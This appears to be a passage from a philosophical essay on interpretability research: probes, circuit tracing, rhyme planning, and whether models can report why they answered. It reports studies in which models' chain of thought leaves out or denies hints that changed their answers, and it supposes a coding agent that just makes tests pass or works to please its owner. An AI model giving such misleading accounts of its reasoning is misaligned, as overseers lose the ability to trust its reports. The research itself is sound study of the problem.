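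When a language model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, one for each neuron. Two numbers specify a point on a flat map, and a longer list specifies a point in a space with more dimensions. Many researchers think that a feature is a direction in this space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of furriness. The further the point lies in the "furry" direction, the more strongly the network registers something furry in the text.

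Researchers can look for a feature by training a probe, a small separate program that predicts from a layer's numbers whether the text has some property. Like a neuron, a linear probe computes a weighted sum and adds a constant. If the total is positive, it predicts that the text has the property. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, which produce 0.9 and 0.2 for a sentence about tax and 0.1 and 0.8 for a sentence about football. A probe for tax with weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of 0 gets 0.7 for the first sentence and −0.7 for the second, so it classifies both correctly.

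A successful probe shows that a network's internal state contains certain information, but not that the network uses it. A detective may tell from the mud on a man's boots which path he took, though the man never used the mud to find his way. Millière and Buckner (2026) make this point about decoding in general in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. To show that a network relies on a state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes.

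A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are less limited in this way. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that overlap slightly, so a single neuron takes part in many unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce a layer's numbers through a much larger layer of its own, in which nearly all the numbers must stay close to zero. This encourages it to use a separate neuron for each feature in the first network. Researchers then label each neuron by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

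Researchers trace circuits to see how features work together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model out of 30 million features and traced how those features affected one another. The trace suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin".

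They then tested this on the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", so it did use an intermediate step, though the trace also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish successes, so their cases show what can happen inside a model but not how often it happens.

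### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known feature, from the older model Claude 3 Sonnet, was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or described it without naming it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found this feature and millions of others by applying a sparse autoencoder to the model. Anthropic lists Japanese, Chinese and Greek among the languages in which the feature was active, and it also responded to pictures of the bridge.

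This shows that the feature was sensitive to the bridge, but a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general would have been too. Templeton and colleagues therefore also tested whether the feature was specific to the bridge, and found that it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. Finally, they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, and the model's replies turned to the bridge in every conversation. Its reply to a question about its physical form was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

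Beckmann and Queloz treat the feature as evidence of conceptual understanding, the lowest of three tiers in their account. They take understanding something to mean grasping connections. At the lowest tier, a system connects the many ways one thing can appear, such as its name, a description and a photograph. At the next tier, state-of-the-world understanding, it connects things by facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco, and keeps track of changes. At the highest tier, principled understanding, it finds a rule that unifies many facts.

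There are two reasons to be careful about the Golden Gate Bridge feature. First, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the label fits only the feature's strongest activations, and that most of its activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Labeling a feature by its strongest examples can make it seem more specific than it is. Second, the intervention set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, far above any level it reaches when the model reads a travel guide. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but we would learn more about its ordinary role by switching it off while the model answers questions about San Francisco.

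Even so, the feature responded to a photograph, a Greek sentence and an English nickname that were all about the same thing. No list of common word sequences could do that, so the model had something that works like part of a concept.

### Keeping track of a board

A network's knowledge of facts seems to depend largely on layers that add information when a feature becomes active. In a simplified picture, a strong weight connects the neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge to one for "in San Francisco", so activating the first activates the second. However, some facts change from moment to moment, and a fixed weight can't change with them.

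Beckmann and Queloz's main example of keeping up is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned from written lists of moves in the board game Othello. It never saw a board or the rules. A player may place a disc only where it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs then change colour, so you have to know the current colour of every disc to know which moves are legal. Othello-GPT almost always produced legal moves, even after an opening that the researchers had excluded from its training by removing every game that began with it.

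Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares. Linear probes for "black" and "white" did badly, but more complicated ones got as few as 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked nearly perfectly when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. Both groups also altered the network's internal representation of the board. When Li and colleagues changed a disc from black to white in that representation, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

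A sceptic might compare this with a climate model. Someone who knows enough meteorology can find jet streams in the model's numbers, but nobody thinks that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply partly that the network represents the board in a simple format that people can read. Our being able to read it doesn't seem important, since that doesn't give the network understanding. But the simple format also matters because the network's next layer can read it too. If a linear probe can pick out a square's state with one weighted sum, so can the next layer, because its neurons compute weighted sums.

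The intervention is a better reply to the sceptic, because it shows that the network's choice of move depends on the internal board. It isn't a full answer, though, because a climate model's output also depends on its internal state. If you shifted the jet stream in the model, its rain would fall somewhere else.

Othello-GPT is also less consistent than a player who looks at the board. Near the end of a game, it seems to rely less on its internal board, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb are enough once few squares are empty.

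### A rule for adding on a circle

The highest tier has the clearest example, since researchers could work out nearly everything the network did. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a very small network on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock face numbered 0 to 112. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, and 130 − 113 leaves 17.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network was trained on some of them. It soon got all of those right and nearly all the others wrong, as we would expect if it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its score on the others rose to almost 100 per cent. The researchers had added a penalty for large weights, which favours one compact method over thousands of memorised answers. Without the penalty, the score on the other sums didn't rise in this way.

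The network had learned a method that uses rotation. It represents each number as an angle, where one step is 1/113 of a full turn, or about 3.19 degrees. The number 50 is then 159.3 degrees and 80 is 254.9 degrees. They add up to 414.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the angle for 17. No separate step is needed to find the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

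The network doesn't add the angles directly. It represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines them using a school formula, where *w* is the size of one step:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

For 50 and 80, this gives

(−0.935 × −0.261) − (0.354 × −0.965) ≈ 0.586

which is also the cosine of 54.2 degrees. The number 96 has the same cosine as 17, since it lies equally far round the circle in the other direction, so the network computes the sine of the sum as well, with a similar formula.

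It then has to choose an answer. It gives every candidate *c* from 0 to 112 a score of

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

which is the cosine of the angle that remains after turning back by *c* steps. For 17, this leaves 130 − 17 = 113 steps, exactly one full turn, and the cosine is 1. No other candidate reaches 1, but 18 comes within 0.002 of it, so a little noise could lead to the wrong answer.

The network avoids this by doing the same calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds. With two circles, one of them turning 40 times as fast as the other (speeds chosen here for illustration), the scores are:

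| Candidate | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 18 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.39 |
| 34 | 0.586 | 0.994 | 1.58 |

On the fast circle, 18 is far from the right place and 34 is close to it, but 34 scores badly on the slow circle. Only 17 gets the full score on both. The network used five speeds, which widened the gap between the right answer and every wrong one.

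At various points in training, Nanda and colleagues also switched off either the parts that carried out this method or everything else. They found that the method had begun to form while the network still relied on memorised answers. The network's score on new sums shot up only later, as the penalty removed what it had memorised, so someone looking only at the scores would have missed the method forming.

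Beckmann and Queloz argue that this small circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, because it connects thousands of facts through one true principle and applies to new cases. It differs from Ned Block's machine, which could only look up replies that someone had written down.

But a pocket calculator also applies one general procedure to sums nobody has typed in before, and if that is enough for understanding, the calculator understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that engineers gave the calculator its procedure, whereas the network found its own. That difference doesn't seem to settle which of them understands, since a pupil who learns long division from her teacher may understand it as well as one who works it out alone.

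A better way to compare the network with a person is by what else each can do with its rule. If a clock had 114 hours instead of 113, someone who understood modular addition would adjust at once. The network can't accommodate the new number, because 113 is built into all its angles. It has a principle, but can't use it to explain why the answer is 17 or what would have made it 16.

### Several mechanisms at once

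Large language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, rather than a single rule. Nikankin and colleagues (2025), whose work Beckmann and Queloz discuss, found that each heuristic narrows down the answer. When a model adds 47 and 38, for example, one heuristic might favour numbers between 80 and 89, another odd numbers, and another numbers ending in 5. Only 85 satisfies all three, although none of them adds 47 and 38.

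Such a model may have some understanding of addition. If one mechanism always finds the right group of ten numbers and another always finds the last digit, together they always give the right answer. But each heuristic may work only for sums that were common in training, and a model can get full marks on an ordinary test while relying on heuristics that fail on longer numbers.

Beckmann and Queloz think this is typical. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, some general rules and others little better than memorised text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku has to name the sport Michael Jordan plays, words like "plays" and "sport" in the prompt make every sport more likely, while his name separately makes basketball more likely and other sports less so.

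Other mechanisms can also override one that works correctly. Researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of arguments. Yet the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and vegetations being "institutions" than an equally valid one about apples being edible fruits, because mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the sentences outweighed the circuit.

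Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two kinds of mechanism throughout a model by removing weights that make little difference to its average error. The model became much worse at reciting texts and at recalling facts without a source to consult, but its logical reasoning largely survived. This suggests that a model's general methods are partly separate from its memorised material.

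People also combine shortcuts with general rules. You probably know 7 × 8 by heart, but that doesn't mean you can't multiply. It matters which mechanism determines the answer when they disagree. If you added up eight sevens and got a different answer from the one you remembered, you would trust the addition. Beckmann and Queloz doubt that language models have much of this ability to overrule their own shortcuts. We could test it by finding a heuristic inside a model, then asking questions on which the heuristic and the general rule give different answers.

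### Planning a rhyme

None of this concerns what an output is for. One version of Othello-GPT learned from computer-generated games with random moves. It kept an accurate internal representation of the board, although nothing in its training could have shown that people try to win. Another version learned from expert games, and its predictions also depended on squares that didn't affect whether a move was legal. It may have learned something about what makes a move good, but predicting the moves of a player who wants to win isn't the same as wanting to win.

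The best-known sign that a model works towards something comes from an experiment with poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and asked for a rhyming second line. The model wrote one comparing the man's hunger to a starving rabbit. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written a word of the second line. This suggests that the model, although it writes one token at a time, was working towards a rhyme from the start of the line rather than looking for one at the end.

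When the experimenters suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had helped produce the word "like", which introduced the comparison. The experimenters could also insert a feature for a word they chose. In 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. In the rabbit poem, inserting a feature worked only at the line break. The experimenters found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

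In one of the successful trials, the experimenters inserted "green" after a first line ending in "light", and the model wrote a fluent line about a meadow that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme. So the inserted feature got the model to write towards a word, but nothing checked whether the word still served its purpose of completing the rhyme. This isn't decisive, because the experimenters inserted the word artificially, and a person might not cope well with comparable interference in her brain. Still, a poet who found herself heading for "green" would normally notice that it didn't rhyme with "light".

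Later studies agree that models often have information about a coming rhyme, but disagree about how many models use it. Maar et al. (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, changed the rhyme and the words leading up to it by altering a model's state at the end of the previous line. They report this for models with as few as a billion weights and call such planning universal. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from three families at more than ten sizes. Their probes could find the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced a model's state at certain points with its state from a different run, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to rely on the rhyme information there.

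The two results may be compatible. Pushing a model's state hard towards "-ight" can show that the state is able to influence the line, while swapping in a state from an ordinary run comes closer to testing whether it normally does.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses a stricter definition of planning, in which an internal state must cause a particular later word and also shape the words before it so that the later word fits. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". Larger models in the Qwen-3 family did better on simple tasks like this. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. These plans are modest, and *What's the plan?* likewise compares them to the limited planning people do as they speak.

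### Whether a plan is an intention

In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses five features that are typical of human intentions:

- They have a directive function. Believing that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to fit the facts, whereas intending to put beer there is supposed to change them.
- They can concern the distant future as well as the next few seconds.
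- They can be abstract. Someone who intends to get a well-paid job may not yet have decided which job.
- They involve commitment. An intention settles the matter between conflicting desires, and we don't drop it without a reason.
- They guide further planning. If you intend to go abroad next summer, you have to buy a ticket, and you can't also agree to be at home.

Williams thinks a state can have some of these features without the others, so there may be no simple answer to whether a model has intentions.

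The "rabbit" state fits the criterion of directive function fairly well, because its role is to bring about a word, not to report one. It also guides some planning, since the model chooses "like" as a step towards the comparison. But this planning extends only one line ahead and concerns a particular word, not a broader aim that the model could achieve in different ways. Commitment is harder to assess. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, which looks more like two competing desires than a settled choice. And the "green" line suggests that the model keeps a planned word even when it has a good reason to drop it.

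Williams also considers states that represent a task. If you give a model the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old" and then the word "up", it will answer "down", and researchers have looked for the internal state that represents finding opposites. Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's features for opposites with features for synonyms. The model then gave a synonym of "small" instead of an opposite in English, French and Chinese, though they had to make the synonym features six times as strong as normal.

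Such a state is abstract, because it applies to any adjective in any of these languages. It represents what the model should produce, and the calculator has no such state. But it doesn't represent why anyone wants an opposite. The same features would presumably be active in the model whether the user was a teacher making a vocabulary test or a man solving a crossword.

A model may nevertheless represent something about why people write what they do. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that predicting a text well requires inferring what its author believes and wants. For example, the next sentence of a letter is more likely to mention a receipt if the writer wants a refund. Andreas surveys evidence that models represent such goals and use these representations when generating text. If he is right, training on text can give a model information about purposes, though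 they are the purposes of the people who wrote the text.

Agents offer a more direct way to look for goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model that had to reach a goal square on a grid with obstacles. They could work out roughly where the model and the goal were from the model's internal states. Its moves mostly fitted this inner map, and many of its apparent mistakes could be explained by errors in the map. Objects that resembled the goal could still mislead it. In Davidson's terms, the map might supply the belief part of a reason for moving left. It is less clear what supplies the desire, since knowing where the goal is doesn't by itself make an agent go there.

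### From a state that a network uses to understanding

Goldstein and Levinstein survey several theories of what makes an internal state a representation, and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. Depending on the theory, the state must carry information, play the right causal role, match the structure of what it represents, or have an appropriate history of selection. Even if they are right, representing something is much less than understanding it. The three-number loan formula carries information about an applicant's debt that affects the score, but it doesn't understand lending.

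Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that matching features or circuits to beliefs, desires and intentions is too fragile to establish whether a model has them, and that research on models' internals has to start from behaviour. The disputed label of the Golden Gate feature supports their view. We call a feature "rabbit" only because of the texts in which it is active and what the model writes when someone changes it.

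But behavioural evidence also needs to be supplemented with evidence from inside the network. The network that added on a circle gave the same correct answers to its training sums before and after it found the rule. Millière and Buckner recommend combining careful behavioural experiments with interventions, because a model can be right for the wrong reasons. They also warn against concluding that a model only predicts tokens just because it was trained to, a mistake they call the redescription fallacy. The circle method supports this warning, since the network was trained only to match the answers.

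Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that an agent also needs unity. A system can contain many representations, each with a definite content, and still not act as one agent, because they may drive it toward conflicting actions. Engineers who want to build an agent have to give it ways to make its states consistent and unify its purposes. Beckmann and Queloz's motley mix is therefore a problem for agency as well as for trust. If one mechanism in the coding agent represents the owner's worry about refunds, and a stronger one just makes the tests pass, it isn't obvious that the agent as a whole understands what the repair is for.

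To look for such a mechanism, researchers could search for a feature that is active whenever someone is worried about having overcharged people, whether she runs a shop, a school or a car park. They could then tell the agent that the shop is closing tonight. If the agent normally proposed a list of customers to refund, but stopped when they suppressed the feature, its knowledge of the owner's worry would be helping to guide its work. This result would be much better evidence than a sensible paragraph from the agent about overcharged customers.

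The same method might distinguish the agent that wants the right tax from the one that wants to please the owner. Researchers could leave the request and the code unchanged and suppress whatever represents the owner's approval. If the agent then stopped correcting the tax, it was probably working for her approval. If it still corrected the tax, the result would be harder to interpret. The agent might care about the tax, the researchers might have mislabeled a feature that is active whenever a story ends well, or the agent might have a second mechanism for pleasing people that nobody has found.

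## Whether a model knows why it gave its answer

We could more simply ask the coding agent whether it is working for the owner's approval. We ask people for their reasons, and on many accounts someone who acts for a reason can usually say what it was. Unlike a screwdriver, a language model nearly always gives an answer, and researchers can check whether it is accurate.

Many people already rely on these answers. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of research papers that use chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, also treat it as a way of interpreting the model.

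### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) includes a very small test of this kind. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9, which is the method children learn at school.

The researchers had traced the features that produced the answer and found two paths running in parallel. One path dealt with rough sizes, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to activate a feature for sums near 92. The other dealt only with last digits, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together gave the right answer, though neither carried a 1. The researchers found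 the same features when they traced the conversation in which the model was asked to explain its answer.

The model confabulated when it was asked "How did you get that?", because it described carrying the 1, which didn't happen. The same explanation would have been a good answer to "How do you know it's 95?", which is a request for a justification, since carrying the 1 justifies 95 whether or not anybody did it.

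The mismatch between the model's explanation and its method could arise from training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, and most of those people had carried the 1. It had to learn to add without any such example, and it developed its own method. Learning to predict text did not require the explanation to match the method.

### Hints that models don't mention

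A chain of thought might be more accurate than an explanation given afterwards, since the model writes it before answering and can use it to reach the answer. Sometimes it does describe the real steps. When Claude worked on a problem involving the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the square root of 64, as Claude's written reasoning implied. But Claude also sometimes claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, and the researchers found no sign that it had.

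A hint could make Claude reason backwards from the suggested answer. In one example, the researchers asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which makes the answer 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the answer should have been 3. Claude had apparently divided 4 by 5 to get a cosine that fit the hint.

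Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer. In one experiment, they gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their reasoning discussed only the content of the question. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result refutes a simple picture in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone leads to the answer.

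The models in that experiment are now very old. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested newer ones that developers had trained to reason at length. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Suppose a model chooses C at first, but chooses A when the question also mentions that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The professor's opinion has presumably changed its answer, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate they reported was

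answers changed by a hint that the reasoning acknowledges ÷ all answers changed by a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives their results as 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that acknowledged it, so the omissions weren't just a result of brevity. Some reasoning models deny that there was a hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) quotes the reply "I don't see any hints in this question" from a model whose answer the hint had changed.

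Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent to 89.9 per cent, so the earlier results were not typical of all models. Training methods affected the rates more than model size did. The rates also depended on how answers were classified. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 changed answers and got results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

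He also searched for keywords and found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. He suggests that models recognise a hint's influence but hide it from the user. That seems too strong, because a final answer is usually a summary, and people leave things out of summaries without trying to hide them. A keyword match also shows only that the model mentioned the professor, not that it recognised the professor's influence.

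*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The objection has some merit. Suppose a juror changes her mind because another juror's remark makes her look at the fingerprints again. If she says the fingerprints convinced her, she has left out the remark but hasn't misdescribed her reason. Similarly, a hint might lead a model to look at option A again and find a good argument for it. We could test this by giving the model its own argument without the hint. If it still chooses A, the argument may be its reason. If it goes back to C, the professor's hint was probably why it chose A.

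Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again in a separate conversation when asked whether the second is longer than the first. If it gives different arguments each time for the same "yes", those arguments probably didn't produce the answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

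### When the working has to be on the page

A model can follow a professor's opinion without writing out any working, so METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025, tested hints that were harder to use. One gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. METR chose mathematical problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer must have come from the hint.

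METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't use the hint without writing something down. There were only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the hint. A second model, which saw the problem and the first model's reasoning but not the hint, also nearly always detected when the first model had used one.

However, METR counts reasoning as faithful in a relaxed sense if it shows the main steps, even if it misstates where they came from. In a made-up example, a model multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7, as the hint requires, but writes that it saw the instructions in a dream. Many of METR's runs, including runs with difficult hints, would fail if the model had to acknowledge the hint. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the hints reliably.

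The relaxed standard makes sense for METR, which wants to know whether people can catch a model doing something harmful. But the standard doesn't require the model to know anything about itself. A pupil's rough working shows her teacher that she multiplied 8 by 2, even if she says she guessed, because she needed the working to get the answer.

This also limits which reasons we can expect to find in a chain of thought. The coding agent will probably write out the comparison if it has to compare three ways of calculating the tax, but it can prefer the repair that will please the owner without writing anything.

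### Reporting weights that came from training

There is better evidence that models can sometimes report what influences them. Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to make choices, such as which flat to buy, by giving particular weights to different attributes. With invented figures, one rule might be

score = 7 × light + 2 × quiet

Researchers picked weights at random for the attributes of a flat and trained models on the resulting choices. If light has a weight of 7 and quiet a weight of 2, a flat rated 6 for light and 9 for quiet scores 42 + 18 = 60. Another rated 8 for light and 3 for quiet scores 56 + 6 = 62, so the model should choose the second. When the researchers asked how much each attribute mattered, the models gave accurate answers.

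This experiment is a better test than asking a model how it did a sum, because the weights are random. A model can learn from books how people add, but it couldn't have learned from them that light should count three and a half times as much as quiet. Plunkett and colleagues also trained models to describe their weights more accurately, and the training improved the models' descriptions of other decisions, including some that the researchers hadn't taught them to make.

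Accuracy alone doesn't show how a model finds its weights. It might compare a few hypothetical pairs of flats and check which it would choose, as a woman might discover how much she cares about quiet by imagining a house beside a railway. She would still know what moves her. But she could probably also say why quiet matters, for instance because she works at night. The models' training gave them no further reason for the weights, so they would have to make one up if asked.

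### Thoughts that a researcher put there

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets out four conditions for a model's report to show awareness of its own state:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer because developers trained it to fails this condition.
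- The model doesn't work out its state by reading what it has already written.
- The model registers that it is in this state before it reports it. If an experimenter makes a model more likely to write "love", it may begin "I am thinking about" and then simply write the likeliest word.

To test the second condition, Lindsey changed the model's state himself. For example, he recorded a model's activity as it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activity for a control text, and added the difference to its activity during a different conversation. He had told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. In a published example, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed a thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It said this before writing anything that could have given the subject away. When the injection had the right strength and was made in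 the right layer, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time.

Whether 20 per cent is impressive depends on how often a model answers yes when no thought has been injected. Suppose half of 100 trials contain an injected thought, as in the prompt for a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). A model that detects 20 per cent of them correctly answers yes ten times. Those answers are no evidence of an injected thought if the model also answers yes in 20 per cent of the other 50 trials, but if it never raises a false alarm, every yes is right. On control trials, Opus 4.1 usually answered that it detected nothing. It also had to name the thought, and a false alarm would rarely include the right name.

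Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail, and that a successful report can contain invented details. For example, Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as "overly intense", which we have no way to check. He also hasn't shown directly that the models meet the fourth condition. A simple mechanism that responds to anything unusual might explain part of the result.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking the model for a reason. He put an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it, and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. But if he also added a pattern for bread to the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal activity, and not just on whether the word made sense in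 the conversation. We would want this kind of dependence if a model told us that it had meant to correct the tax.

### What a model can put into words

If models can report some of their states and not others, it would help to know which. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for the states that a model is ready to talk about. For each layer, the paper calculates how a tiny change in the model's state would affect what the model writes at that point or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary, and moving the state in that direction makes the model more likely to write the word at some point. The paper calls the part of the model's activity made up of a few of these directions the J-space.

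In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was active just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced that direction with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". They repeated the test with other subjects, such as countries and animals, and counted a swap as successful if the new word became one of the model's five most likely answers. Swaps using these directions succeeded 88 per cent of the time.

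They then split the model's full internal pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping it worked 59 per cent of the time, while swapping the outside part worked only 5 per cent of the time, although they made both changes equally strong. So most of the internal pattern for a concept has little effect on what the model reports.

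The part it doesn't report can still affect what it does. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

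After the swap, the model would report that the passage was in French but continue it in Spanish. Its report and its writing depended on different internal states. The researchers created this mismatch, but it shows how a model could confabulate without any tendency to deceive. Something similar may have happened with 36 + 59 if the model couldn't report what the two paths computed, but this is a guess because nobody used this method on that sum. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-space of Claude Opus 4.5 contained 21, then 42, then 49, so a model might report steps like these more accurately.

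The experiments also support METR's view of written reasoning. Suppressing the J-space harmed the model's answers to math problems much less when the model could write out its steps. The written steps seem to have served some of the functions that the J-space would otherwise serve.

The J-space may not contain anything as complex as a reason. The method finds single words and doesn't show how they fit together. If "tests", "customers" and "refund" were all active while the coding agent was working, the agent might be running the tests because customers need refunds, or running them first and leaving the refunds for later. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that models organise these concepts in ways their method can't detect.

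Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models. *J-Space*, by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model. This is encouraging, but it falls well short of independently repeating the swaps.

### Stockings and photographs

The work on the J-space was inspired by global workspace theory, which holds that most processing in the human brain happens in separate specialised systems, and that people can report only the small amount of information that becomes available to many of them at once. For example, you can describe your plan to go shopping, but not how your brain turns the lines and curves on a page into words (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace.

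People also give false explanations of things they think they can describe. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often answer such questions by applying a plausible theory about why anyone would make that choice, rather than by observing what went on in their own minds.

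In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for a reason, but sometimes they used a conjuring trick to swap in the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. In the remaining cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details that only the wrong photograph contained. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

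So a model that sometimes confabulates may still have reasons. The man with the photograph presumably had reasons for many other things he did that day. We also shouldn't expect a model to describe its circuits, just as we don't expect a loan officer to describe her neurons.

But the comparison with people doesn't make a model's explanation any more believable. The experiments on people also used unusual situations. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of the stockings, and Johansson's participants had no reason to expect a conjuring trick. People explain ordinary errands much more reliably. If a woman says she is going out to buy milk and you show her a full bottle in the fridge, she will probably stay at home. The models in the experiments with hints, however, were answering questions, which is what people mostly use them for.

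Unlike people, models have also learned from so many human explanations that they can produce a plausible one even for things they didn't do. To test whether a model knows why it gave its answer, we therefore need a case where the plausible explanation differs from the true one, as it did when Plunkett and colleagues picked their weights at random.

Developers could do the same with the coding agent. They could train one copy to choose repairs mainly by whether the tax comes out right, and another mainly by whether the owner sounds pleased, without describing either preference to them. They could then ask both copies why they had chosen a repair that satisfied both preferences. If the second copy said it was trying to please the owner, its explanation would probably depend on the preference that caused its choice. If both copies wrote about overcharged customers, they would only be giving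 the answer expected of a good programmer.

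## How people ascribe reasons to machines

People usually ascribe reasons to a machine without waiting for it to explain what it did. When the coding agent runs the tests again, the shop owner may tell a friend that it did so because it wanted to be sure. She may be speaking figuratively, as a driver does when he says his car doesn't want to start. She may find this a useful way to predict what the agent will do, whatever goes on inside it. Or she may mean literally that the agent wanted to be sure and ran the tests for that reason.

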